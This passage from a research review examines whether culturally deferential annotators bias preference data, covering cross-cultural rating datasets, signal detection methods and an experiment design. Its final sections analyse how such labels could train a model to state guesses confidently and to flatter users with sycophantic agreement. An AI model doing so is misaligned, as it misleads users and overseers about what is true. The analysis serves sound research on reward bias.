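Adding zones significantly improved the model in six of the eight datasets and reduced the variance between raters by an average of 5.08%. Much of that average comes from CulturalFrames, a dataset about stereotypes in AI-generated images, where the reduction was 18.4%. The other seven datasets averaged about 3.2%. Raters from each culture saw different images in CulturalFrames, so differences between the images could explain some of the apparent difference between raters.

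Differences in age, gender and ethnicity don't seem to explain the effect of culture. When the model already included the available demographics, adding zones still reduced the variance by 4.64% on average.

There is also slight evidence that upbringing matters more than a person's current country or nationality. In PRISM, a dataset of chatbot conversations, zones based on country of birth fitted the ratings slightly better than zones based on country of residence. In a dataset of AI-generated images, country of birth was a significant predictor and nationality was not. But nationality may be less reliable, because people with more than one may report whichever gets them higher pay.

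#### Traditional values and deference

The traditional–secular axis is the closest measure to power distance in this analysis. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the axis, based on the World Values Survey's website, that lists "deference to authority" among traditional values. Used alone, the axis significantly predicted ratings in six of the eight datasets, but not in PRISM.

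This is poor evidence for deference, because traditional values also include religion, family ties and national pride. One of the comments that divided raters attacked the Catholic Church. All five raters from traditional, self-expressive countries found it harmful, while none of the eight from secular, self-expressive countries did. Religious feeling explains this split at least as well as respect for authority.

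#### Items that only one group found unsafe

Saakyan and colleagues also estimated how many problems a less diverse pool of raters would miss. They divided countries into four groups by which side of each axis they fell on. For each item, they calculated the probability that most people in each group would call it unsafe, and they counted the item as culturally sensitive if this was likely in one group but unlikely in the others. In most datasets, roughly 10% of items met this definition.

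That figure depends on rather little evidence per item, since three ratings were enough to represent a group. If each of the four groups has three raters, and two raters in one group call an item unsafe while no one else does, the item scores 0.57, above the cutoff of 0.5. Two people's opinions can therefore get an item classified as culturally sensitive. With a stricter cutoff of 0.7, the share falls to about 3%.

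When only one group objected to an item, it was usually the group with traditional and survival values. That group alone objected to 481 of the 738 culturally sensitive items in three datasets, which together contain all but a few hundred of such items. In one of the three, DICES-990, American and Indian raters judged the safety of chatbot conversations. The Indian raters alone judged 107 of its 130 culturally sensitive items unsafe.

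These raters were not generally reluctant to criticize a model, despite India's high power distance score. This counts against the simplest version of the deference hypothesis, in which annotators from hierarchical countries approve everything. But the client had asked them to judge safety, so objecting was also a way of doing what the client wanted. Raters also need less confidence in their own knowledge to call a reply harmful than to call it false.

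### Preference data that researchers could reanalyze

Two public datasets are closer to ordinary model training and record each annotator's choices separately. Researchers could use them to look for differences between countries, although neither measures attitudes to authority.

#### PRISM

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries. Each was supposed to have six conversations with chatbots: two on any topic, two about their values and two about something controversial. Participants wrote their own opening prompts, received up to four answers from different models, and scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The researchers recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show participants the number. They deliberately gave no guidelines about what makes a good answer.

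The lack of guidelines makes PRISM useful for studying deference to the model, because participants had few clues about what the client wanted. A researcher could count the hedges and strengtheners in each answer, check its facts, and see whether a participant scored assertive answers higher than hesitant ones to the same prompt. The researcher could then test whether that preference is stronger among people born in countries with high power distance. PRISM links each score to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile, so the analysis could control for education and English proficiency.

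Participants also rated how factual their highest-scored answer was, but these ratings are limited evidence of whether some groups noticed errors more often. Participants didn't rate the factuality of the other answers, so the data don't show which errors they noticed in those. They also wrote their own prompts, so people from different countries weren't judging the same answers. And most of the conversations were about values or controversies, where there is often no error to find.

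#### Community Alignment

The larger dataset, Community Alignment, from Zhang and colleagues at Meta, contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Annotators chose their favorite of four answers, both for prompts they wrote and for prompts Meta supplied. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so people can be compared on identical answers.

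Annotators explained their choice in 44% of comparisons. A researcher could find answers that contain factual errors and count how often annotators in each country mention the errors in their explanations. A low count would only suggest deference to the model, because an annotator who doesn't mention an error may have cared more about something else. A researcher could also use the dataset to test how often annotators prefer answers that agree with the user, which is a separate question from whether they defer to the model.

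Pay could complicate any comparison between countries. Annotators earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their education and country. If people in one country mentioned fewer errors, a researcher would have to check whether they had also been paid less.

#### The survey behind Community Alignment

Before building the dataset, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among four answers to everyday requests, such as help with writing or travel plans. For most prompts, the researchers selected three of the answers to represent different positions on one of the World Values Survey's two axes. People within each country varied a great deal in the values they preferred, but these values did not explain differences between the countries. Zhang and colleagues think this may be because the prompts weren't political. The axes that predict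 judgments of harm may therefore do little to predict ordinary preferences.

The countries differed in how often people chose the fourth answer, which was the model's default reply. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Hofstede's power distance scores for the five countries rise in the same order (40, 50, 68, 69 and 77).

This match is weak evidence that power distance explains the differences. Ranking the five countries by national income gives almost the same order, and the default reply was no more authoritative than the other answers. Many participants also read translations, including half of those in India. With so few countries, a strong relationship with power distance can easily appear even if power distance isn't the cause.

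### Why there is no direct evidence

Existing studies have some of the features that a direct test of the deference hypothesis would need, but none has all of them:

| Study | Judged a model's answers | Recorded factual errors | Measured attitudes to authority | Same items in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Davani and colleagues | No | No | Yes, as a moral value | Yes |
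| Lee and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes |
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Only a factuality rating of the favorite answer | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Only if annotators mentioned them | No | Yes, in the survey |

A relevant study may exist in a thesis or in a field that machine learning researchers rarely read. Companies that hire annotators in several countries could use their existing records to compare how often annotators in each country flag errors. Flag rates alone couldn't show that deference caused any difference, though.

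## How can deference be told apart from skill, leniency and language?

Annotators who flag few errors may have missed them, may go easy on everybody's work, or may be reluctant to contradict the model. To separate skill from reluctance, a researcher has to know how often annotators flag correct answers and how often they flag wrong ones. To separate deference from general leniency, the researcher also has to show annotators the same answers attributed to different sources.

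### Missing an error or keeping quiet about it

Signal detection theory can separate skill from reluctance. Psychologists first used it to study perception, such as whether a listener hears a faint tone. Its later uses include lie detection, medical diagnosis and factory inspection (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999, *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*).

Applied to annotation, the theory assumes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion. Wrong answers arouse more on average, but the two kinds overlap, because some errors look plausible and some true statements look odd. An annotator flags an answer when suspicion passes a personal threshold. The hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers the annotator flags. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct answers the annotator flags. Two formulas turn these rates into measures of skill and reluctance:

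sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

flagging threshold: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.80) = 0.84 and z(0.20) = −0.84. Sensitivity is the distance, in standard deviations, between the annotator's average suspicion of wrong answers and of correct ones. If it is zero, the annotator can't tell the two apart. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means the annotator leans toward not flagging, and a negative c means they lean toward flagging. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same formulas to language models deciding when to act, so a researcher could compare human and AI annotators on the same scale.

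Suppose three pools of annotators each check 100 answers, and the researcher has planted an error in 20 of them:

| Pool | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Threshold (c) | Share of all answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 | 0 | 32% |
| B | 0.63 | 0.09 | 1.67 | 0.50 | 20% |
| C | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0 | 42% |

Pools B and C catch the same share of errors for different reasons. B's annotators are as skilled as A's but need to be surer before they flag an answer, while C's are no more reluctant to flag than A's but much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The raw flag rate is even more misleading, because C flags the most answers but about 30 of its 42 flags are on correct ones.

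Clients who plant errors and count how many each annotator catches can't tell whether an annotator who misses many of them fails to see them or is reluctant to report them. They also need to include answers they know to be correct and count how many of those the annotator marks as wrong. Clients who mistake the cause can waste money on the wrong remedy. Stanislaw and Todorov describe factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on, usually because their threshold for calling an item faulty has changed. The remedies that work for this would fail if the inspectors had become less able to see the faults.

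#### Limits of the formulas

Sensitivity and threshold should be calculated separately for each annotator, because Stanislaw and Todorov advise combining data only from people with similar skill and thresholds. With few answers per person, some rates will be 0 or 1, which makes z infinite. A common fix is to add 0.5 to the numbers of hits and false alarms, and 1 to the numbers of wrong and correct answers. For an annotator who flags 5 of 10 wrong answers and none of 40 correct ones, H = 5.5/11 and F = 0.5/41, which gives a sensitivity of 2.25 and a threshold of 1.12.

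No fix can isolate deference in annotators who never flag anything, because they might see every error and report none, or see none at all. Researchers studying deference most need to understand these annotators.

Sensitivity is independent of the threshold for flagging an answer only if annotators' suspicion varies as much among wrong answers as among correct ones. This may well be false for annotation, since errors range from glaring to nearly invisible. Researchers can check by asking annotators how sure they are, not just whether they would flag the answer.

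A different task avoids the threshold. The researcher shows two answers, says that exactly one contains an error, and asks which. The annotator has to choose one, so reluctance to flag can't affect the result. Annotators with the sensitivity of pools A and B should pick the answer with the error about 88% of the time, and those in pool C about 68%. The two answers need the same tone and the same named source, or deference could affect the choice.

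### Leniency or deference?

Deference is the rise in annotators' threshold for correcting an answer when they believe the same answer comes from an expert system instead of a novice. Pool B's high threshold isn't evidence of deference, because its annotators may be just as slow to correct a student's homework.

If pool B's threshold is 0.50 whoever the supposed author is, the pool is lenient. Another pool with the same skill and the same average threshold might have a threshold of 0.10 for work attributed to a novice and 0.90 for work attributed to an expert. Its annotators would flag 77% of the errors attributed to the novice but only 48% of identical errors attributed to the expert.

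The closest experiment so far gives some reason to doubt that the name of the source matters. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 paid volunteers in Maryland whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some saw only the photographs. Others also saw a verdict, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to a human or to a computer. For each pair, half of these volunteers saw one verdict and half saw the opposite, so the verdicts gave no real information.

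The verdicts moved volunteers' judgments by one step on a seven-point scale. They changed volunteers' threshold but not their sensitivity, and human and computer verdicts had the same effect, although volunteers said they trusted computers more. People seem to have followed a prior judgment simply because they were given one. If annotators treat a model's answer the same way, they may be slow to contradict it, whoever they think wrote it.

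That experiment is only modest evidence against deference. Howard and colleagues compared a human with a computer rather than an expert with a novice. All the volunteers came from one area, and the comparison did not take their attitudes to authority into account.

#### When people stop checking

Deference can also lower sensitivity. Suppose an annotator as skilled as those in pool A checks only half of the expert's answers and accepts the rest unread. The hit rate falls from 0.80 to 0.40 and the false-alarm rate from 0.20 to 0.10. Sensitivity drops from 1.68 to 1.03, while the threshold rises from 0 to 0.77. A researcher who attributed all differences in sensitivity to skill would miss part of the deference.

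Howard and colleagues found no such drop, although an earlier study had suggested that verdicts draw attention away from the faces. Their volunteers had no time limit, and most finished within 15 minutes. Annotators who have to look up facts for hours have much more to gain from skipping the check. Recording how long annotators spend on each answer and whether they open a source would show whether they skip more checks for the expert.

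### Pay, rejection and sensible caution

A high threshold can also be the best policy. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives a formula for the threshold that maximizes a person's rewards. For error flags, it becomes:

best c = ln(β) / d'

β = (share of answers that are correct / share that are wrong) × (cost of a false flag / cost of a missed error)

If 20% of answers contain errors and a missed error is as bad as a false flag, β is 4. The best threshold for someone with pool A's sensitivity is then 1.39 / 1.68, or about 0.82. Pool B's threshold is closer to this than pool A's, and pool B judges about 85 of 100 answers correctly, compared with 80 for pool A. If a missed error is four times as bad as a false flag, β is 1 and pool A's threshold of zero is best.

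Fear of rejection raises the threshold in the same way. If annotators believe a false flag will hurt them twice as much as a missed error, β rises to 8 and the best threshold rises to 1.24. Annotators in poorer countries, which tend to have higher power distance scores, could therefore have higher thresholds even if none of them defer.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make a similar argument about stress. They hypothesize that conditions shared by a whole workforce could push its preferences in one direction, and that this bias would remain after a client combines the labels. They propose a plan for testing this but don't report a finding. Their hypothesis suggests a check, because working conditions can change while upbringing stays the same. If guaranteed pay removes the gap between two countries' annotators, their upbringing probably wasn't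 the main cause.

The formula also complicates the comparison between expert and novice. An annotator might reasonably expect errors in 10% of an expert's answers and 30% of a novice's. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best thresholds would be 1.31 for the expert and 0.50 for the novice. A gap of 0.8 could therefore come from a sensible guess about reliability, without any reluctance to contradict an authority.

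Researchers can largely remove this explanation by planting errors in the same share of answers under each label and telling annotators what that share is. Keeping the shares equal matters even if annotators aren't told, because unequal shares can create a bias. In a 2025 experiment on recognizing letters, *Adding noise can reduce response biases in addition to improving perceptual performance*, researchers deliberately created a bias by making 80% of the letters either consonants or vowels.

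### Yes-saying and extreme answers

People also differ in how they answer questions, whatever the subject. Acquiescence, or yes-saying, is a tendency to agree with any statement, and extreme responding is a preference for the ends of a scale. Both habits vary between countries, and the two best-known studies appear to disagree about whether yes-saying rises with power distance.

Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *The relation between culture and response styles*, analyzed about 18,000 questionnaires from employees in 19 countries. They found that higher power distance was associated with more extreme responding but less yes-saying. In *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017), the management researcher Anne-Wil Harzing reports that her 2006 study of 26 countries linked higher power distance to more of both.

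The studies therefore agree about extreme answers and conflict only about yes-saying. They may conflict partly because Johnson's team had usable data on yes-saying from just ten countries, as Smith, Vignoles and colleagues (2016) point out in *Individual and culture-level components of survey response styles*. The team reported effects of national income and four cultural dimensions, which is a lot to estimate from ten countries.

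The two teams may also have measured different things. Johnson's team counted how often people agreed with both of two opposite statements. He, Bartram and colleagues, in *Response Styles and Personality Traits*, warn that when researchers count "strongly agree" as well as "agree", their measure of yes-saying becomes a weak form of extreme responding. If Harzing's measure had this flaw, the link between power distance and extreme answers could have looked like a link with yes-saying. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas (2013), in *Response Styles in Survey Research*, also report that some of the relationships in Harzing's results changed direction or lost significance when she switched between Hofstede's country scores and GLOBE's.

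Larger and newer data support Harzing's result. Krautz and Hoffmann (2019), in *Cross-cultural application of a practice-oriented acquiescence measure*, studied 236,089 consumers in 30 countries and found that power distance was the cultural dimension that best explained yes-saying. A positive link now seems more likely than a negative one, but 30 countries is a small sample for separating the effect of power distance from that of collectivism, which other studies have repeatedly linked to yes-saying.

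#### What this does to labels

An annotator who tends to say yes will flag more answers when asked "Does this answer contain an error?" and fewer when asked "Is this answer correct?" Asking each question half the time separates this tendency from reluctance to find fault. If an annotator's flagging threshold is 0.3 with the first wording and 0.7 with the second, the average, 0.5, measures their reluctance, and half the difference, 0.2, measures their tendency to say yes.

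These habits may not affect error flags much. Most of the evidence comes from questions about attitudes, and *Response styles in factual items* (He and van de Vijver, 2016) noted that it was unclear whether factual questions produce the same habits.

Extreme responding matters more when preferences are graded. Rules like Meta's for Llama 2 give strong preferences more influence, so annotators who favor the ends of a scale count for more than equally confident annotators who favor the middle. If annotators from hierarchical countries use the ends more, this would partly offset any influence they lose by rating responses as tied out of deference.

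A different scale doesn't necessarily help. Smith and colleagues surveyed 7,122 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. On ordinary agree/disagree questions, yes-saying was more common in groups that valued harmony and openness to influence, but when people compared themselves with short portraits of others, it was more common in groups that valued self-reliance. Ranking looks more promising, since Harzing and 26 collaborators found in a 2009 study that asking people to rank their answers eliminated both habits.

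#### Contaminated measures of deference

Response habits can create a false link between attitudes and labels. Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas describe a marketing study in which concern about health had a 0.28 correlation with ethnocentrism, although there was little reason to expect a connection. After the researchers controlled for response habits, the correlation fell to 0.02. Similarly, someone who agrees with everything could agree both that bosses deserve obedience and that a chatbot's answer is excellent.

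Researchers can measure acceptance of hierarchy by making people choose between statements, so that yes-saying and extreme responding can't affect the answers in the usual way. In a personality test of this kind used by He and colleagues, people pick the statements most and least like them from a small set.

### Reading in a second language

Weak English mainly lowers sensitivity, because annotators miss errors that depend on a word they don't know. It could also raise the threshold for reporting an error if annotators blame their own reading when something looks wrong. Second-language annotators would then seem both less skilled and more deferential, even if their upbringing had no effect.

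Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that people answering rating scales in a second language agree less, choose the endpoints less often and choose the midpoint more often. These tendencies would counteract the yes-saying and extreme answers associated with high power distance, so the two effects could hide each other in a pool of raters working in English.

A design from survey research can separate the effects of language from those of country. In *Does Language Influence Response Styles?*, Harzing (2004) gave students in 14 countries the same questionnaire in either English or their own language, assigning the versions as randomly as possible within each country. Where a country's students differed from British students, she tested whether the questionnaire's language mattered. Language mattered in 25 of 51 comparisons of cultural values and 16 of 34 about the ideal job, but only 5 of 21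 about reasons for choosing a course.

Annotation researchers could do the same by giving half the annotators in each country the task in their own language. If those annotators show higher sensitivity and a lower threshold than the other half, the English version was probably the problem. The result would need care, because people answering in a second language may partly adopt the values of its native speakers, a theory Harzing tested. If that is true of deference, tasks in English would understate how much annotators defer in their own language.

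### Who gets into the pool

Annotators aren't a random sample of their countries, and platforms select them in different ways. If a client recruits experienced workers in one country and newcomers in another, any difference in labels may come from experience. Filters based on approval ratings also skew the sample toward people who label as clients expect.

This selection can exaggerate or hide the effect of culture. If a study recruits from different platforms in different countries, a difference between the platforms can look like a difference between the countries. Applying the same strict filter everywhere can make annotators from different countries much more alike than the countries' populations are. A study of annotators needs to recruit through at least two platforms in each country so that researchers can compare the gap between platforms with the gap between countries.

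Van Vaerenbergh and Thomas report that yes-saying and choosing the ends of rating scales are generally more common among people with lower incomes and less education. Yes-saying also increases when people are under mental strain, so raters who are short of time may seem more agreeable than raters who are not.

### Anchoring vignettes

When annotators grade errors instead of just flagging them, one person's "serious" may be another's "minor". Anchoring vignettes help reveal such differences. They are short descriptions of fixed cases that every annotator rates on the same scale as the real items. Since everyone rates the same cases, differences in the ratings show how people use the scale.

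Suppose the vignettes are three answers with a trivial, a moderate and a severe error, and annotators grade severity from 1 to 5. One annotator gives them 1, 2 and 4, and another gives them 2, 4 and 5. If both then give a new answer a 3, the first annotator considers it worse than the moderate case, while the second considers it better.

*The Effect of Response Style on Self Reported Conscientiousness across 20 Countries* used vignettes to measure how people in each country used the ends and middle of a scale. Correcting for these differences changed the countries' ranking on conscientiousness.

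The method assumes that everyone understands the vignettes the same way and grades them by the same standard as the real items. Deference breaks the second assumption, because people may be gentler with an expert system than with an anonymous example. This is useful for studying deference, because vignettes attributed to a novice measure general leniency, and correcting for it leaves the extra gentleness toward the expert in the data. Correcting with vignettes attributed to the expert would remove the deference along with the leniency. Smith and colleagues similarly warn that controlling for response habits can remove real differences in what a survey is meant to measure.

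### A decisive experiment

A convincing experiment would give each annotator 240 short answers. The researchers would attribute a third of them to an expert system, a third to a novice and a third to nobody. They would need the unlabeled answers to tell whether people defer to the expert or distrust the novice. Within each third, half the answers would sound assertive and half hesitant.

Each group of 40 answers would contain 8 with seeded errors and 32 that independent experts had confirmed as correct. The researchers would rotate the versions, so that one annotator would see an answer as the expert's assertive statement and another would see the same facts as the novice's hesitant one. Annotators would know that, under every label, one answer in five was wrong. They would receive guaranteed pay, set relative to local wages, and a small bonus that counted missed errors and false flags equally.

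Annotators would say whether they would flag each answer and how sure they were that it was wrong. Someone who reports being 80% sure of an error but doesn't flag it is withholding a judgment, which is much better evidence of deference than a low flag rate. The researchers would also test annotators' knowledge of the relevant facts separately, ideally weeks earlier and mixed with unrelated questions. If an annotator knows that the Peace of Westphalia dates from 1648 but flags 1658 only when a novice wrote it, ignorance can't explain the failure to flag it in other cases.

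The rival explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Sensitivity | Threshold for the novice's answers | Further rise for the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less skill or weaker English | Lower | Little change | None |
| General leniency | Unchanged | Higher | None |
| Fear of rejection | Unchanged | Higher | None, unless people think the client trusts the expert |
| Yes-saying | Unchanged | Depends on the wording | None |
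| Deference | Unchanged, or lower for the expert if people stop checking | Unchanged | Yes |

Assertiveness needs its own comparison because a confident tone could have an effect even without a named authority. If assertive wording raises the threshold equally for the expert and the novice, tone has an effect independent of status. If it raises the threshold mainly for the expert, tone and status reinforce each other.

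To connect the result with upbringing, the researchers would measure each annotator's acceptance of hierarchy and split it into the country's average and the person's deviation from it, as Davani and colleagues did with moral values. For each annotator, deference is the threshold for the expert's answers minus the threshold for the novice's:

deference = b₀ + b₁ × (person's score − country's average) + b₂ × country's average + controls + error

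Here b₀ is the baseline, b₁ measures whether people who accept hierarchy more than their compatriots also defer more, and b₂ measures whether annotators in more hierarchical countries defer more. The controls would include English proficiency, income, education and platform. Researchers have already used signal detection across cultures. For example, *Seeing the self through rose-colored glasses* compares biases in perception among European Canadians, Asian Canadians and Koreans.

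#### How many people and how many countries?

A single annotator's deference score would be imprecise. With pool A's rates and 80 answers under each label, its standard error would be about 0.28, so random variation could easily hide a true difference of 0.2. Averaging over 100 similar annotators reduces the standard error to about 0.03.

Testing whether individual attitudes matter would take about 780 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1. If measurement error accounts for half of the variation in deference scores, the observed correlation would shrink to 0.07, and the test would need about 1,600 people. They could come from just a few countries, because the test compares people from the same country.

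For a claim about countries, the sample size is the number of countries, so hiring even 10,000 more annotators in the same five countries would hardly help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between countries' averages and their annotators' deference, a study needs about 29 countries. For a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 85.

A study with 100 annotators in each of 30 countries could test individual attitudes well and detect a strong relationship across countries. Its 3,000 annotators would be fewer than Davani and colleagues recruited, but each would have to work much longer. At two minutes per answer, the main task would take each person eight hours. The countries should include some that are both rich and hierarchical, such as France. Otherwise, the researchers could mistake the effect of poverty for the effect of power distance.

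## What would deferential feedback teach a model?

Deferential feedback would mainly teach a model to sound confident. If enough labels came from deferential annotators, the model could also learn to give confident wrong answers instead of correct but tentative ones. The effect on sycophancy is harder to predict, because an annotator who sees the model as an authority may be glad when it corrects the user.

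No published study appears to have compared models trained on labels from more deferential annotators with models trained on labels from less deferential ones. Audits of preference data and experiments with other flawed rewards give some idea of what such a comparison would show.

### Two pools of annotators

Suppose two pools of annotators compare a correct but hedged answer with a wrong but confident one. Every annotator adds 1.0 for correctness on the Bradley–Terry scale. Annotators in the first pool add 0.4 for confidence, and those in the second, who defer more to a confident model, add 1.4. The numbers are invented.

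For the first pool, the correct answer leads by 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Since sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65, these annotators choose it 65% of the time. For the second pool, it trails by 0.4, and they choose it 40% of the time. If the second pool supplies a share *s* of the labels, the combined data look like this:

P(correct answer chosen) = 0.65 × (1 − s) + 0.40 × s

A reward model trained on the mixture can't tell which pool a label came from, so it learns the average:

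| Labels from the second pool | Correct answer chosen | Reward of correct answer minus wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65% | +0.60 |
| 30% | 57% | +0.29 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 45% | −0.20 |
| 100% | 40% | −0.40 |

The wrong answer gets the higher reward once the second pool supplies more than about 60% of the labels. At 30%, the correct answer has already lost half its lead. The threshold would be lower if deferential annotators also gave less credit for correctness, perhaps because they assume that both answers are right. If correctness were worth only 0.5 to the second pool, the threshold would be about 41%.

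A real assistant has more than two answers to choose from. Both pools would give the highest reward to a correct, confident answer, so a model that can reliably answer a question learns to answer it plainly, which does no harm. But when its answer is uncertain, hedging lowers the reward by 0.4 or 1.4 whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model learns the harmful habit of stating guesses confidently. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalized hedging in this way.

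#### How training magnifies the gap

Training the assistant can turn a modest preference among annotators into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze an idealized version of this step, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to:

old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose the assistant starts by giving each answer half the time, all the labels come from the second pool, and β is 5. The odds of the wrong answer become e^(5 × 0.4), or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant now gives it 88% of the time, although annotators preferred it only 60% of the time.

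The effect also depends on how often the assistant gave the wrong answer before this training. An error rate of only 1% would rise to about 7%. Deferential labels should therefore do the most damage on questions where the model's answers were already split between right and wrong.

Obvious errors offer some protection against the effects of deferential feedback. Shapira and colleagues show that when training pushes only weakly, the direction of change depends on the average log-odds of annotators' choices, which gives near-unanimous choices a large influence. Suppose the worse kind of answer wins 60% of the time in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where its mistake is absurd. The average log-odds are then (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10, or about −0.09, and training slightly favors the better kind. Annotators who defer only on subtle errors may therefore do less harm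 than a simple count of their choices would suggest.

### More labels can make a shared bias worse

Clients often have several annotators judge the same pair, then keep the majority's choice. This helps when most annotators tend to choose the correct answer. In the first pool, one annotator picks the correct answer 65% of the time, and a majority of five picks it 76% of the time.

In the second pool, voting does the opposite. If *p* is each annotator's chance of picking the correct answer, the chance that at least three of five do so is:

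10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

With *p* at 0.40, this comes to about 0.32, so the majority is right less often than a single annotator. A majority of 101 would be right only about 2% of the time. Voting also hides how divided the annotators were. The wrong answer would win 68% of the majority verdicts of five annotators, and a reward model trained on those verdicts would learn a gap of about −0.75, compared with −0.40 from the individual votes.

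Errors from carelessness are much easier to fix. If annotators in the first pool clicked at random on half the pairs, each would pick the correct answer 57% of the time, but the majority vote of 101 annotators would still be correct about 93% of the time.

An experiment at Anthropic suggests when each case applies. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a persuasive answer that agreed with the user and one that corrected the user and explained why, with five people judging each pair. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues suggest combining more people's preferences as one way to reduce sycophancy. That should work for misconceptions that most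 annotators recognize, but it would backfire for those that most find convincing.

### Would deference make a model sycophantic?

Respect for hierarchy could lead annotators to reward either correction or agreement, depending on where they place the model in that hierarchy. Some may see it as a kind of teacher, whom they expect to correct people, and might think less of it if it backs down when a user objects. Others may see it as a servant, and find it insolent when it contradicts the user.

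Annotators can also favor agreement for reasons unrelated to the model's rank, and Shapira and colleagues mention two. An annotator may prefer an answer that spares the user embarrassment, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the annotator may share the user's mistaken belief and choose the answer that seems true. If the second reason is important, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but did not test it.

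### Do annotators prefer answers that agree with the user?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed audit so far, found only a modest preference for agreement, which varied widely across three public datasets of human choices. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers acted as the user and picked the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted between answers to their own questions. The third, Community Alignment, is Meta's dataset from five countries.

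Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept conversations in which the user made at least one claim. A language model graded how each answer treated the claim, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The agreeability gap is how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Agreeability gap |
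|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% |

The gap was also positive in every dataset, and smallest in Community Alignment, when two other language models did the grading. But the three graders often differed on which of two answers was more agreeable. Random grading errors tend to shrink a difference, so the true gaps may be somewhat larger.

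#### Was the user right?

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore divided the comparisons by whether the user's claim was valid and what it was about. These are four of the resulting gaps:

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
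| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement was much weaker when a moral claim was invalid than when it was contested. Chatbot Arena's voters favored agreement most when their moral claims were invalid, which fits the idea that people like being told they are right. Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred answers that agreed less with invalid moral claims.

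The gaps are much smaller when the comparison counts only agreement the grader judged inappropriate. Such agreement was more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones by 2.3 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because annotators generally like agreement. They add that a dataset full of valid claims could still teach a model that agreement in general earns rewards.

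#### Does the difference come from the annotators' countries?

Community Alignment has the most international annotators of the three datasets and the smallest gap, but evidence suggests this isn't because annotators outside the United States care less for agreement. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues included only the part of Community Alignment assigned to English, the gap was still just +0.7%, so the dataset's other languages don't explain the small gap.

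The second check used only the American annotators in Community Alignment. Their gaps ranged from +12.1% for partly valid factual claims to −14.2% for contested claims about themselves. The average gap across the 16 published categories, weighted by size, is about −1%, although some comparisons count in more than one category. Anthropic's early annotators also lived in the United States, and the gap in their data was +10.6%. Nationality can't explain a difference that large.

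Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute much of the contrast to how each project collected its data. A person voting in an open contest between models may pick a personal favorite, while someone working on a project about diverse values may judge more deliberately. The conversations also differed, with HH-RLHF consisting mostly of factual exchanges and Community Alignment containing more about morals and how users see themselves.

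The American figures also allow a crude comparison between countries within one project. In four of the five categories reported for both the Americans and the whole dataset, the Americans leaned less toward agreement. For contested factual claims, for example, their gap was −4.4%, compared with +1.1% for the whole dataset. We would expect this if people in more hierarchical countries rewarded agreement more, since the United States has the lowest power distance score of the five countries. But it is very weak evidence. The differences are at most about 5.5 points, and chance could produce them, because each choice among four answers counts as three comparisons. The audit doesn't give separate figures for India, Brazil, France or Italy.

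#### Evidence for a stronger preference

Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that an answer's agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of whether annotators chose it. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF on 23 features, including agreement, truthfulness and politeness. They then estimated how much each feature affected the choice when the others were equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

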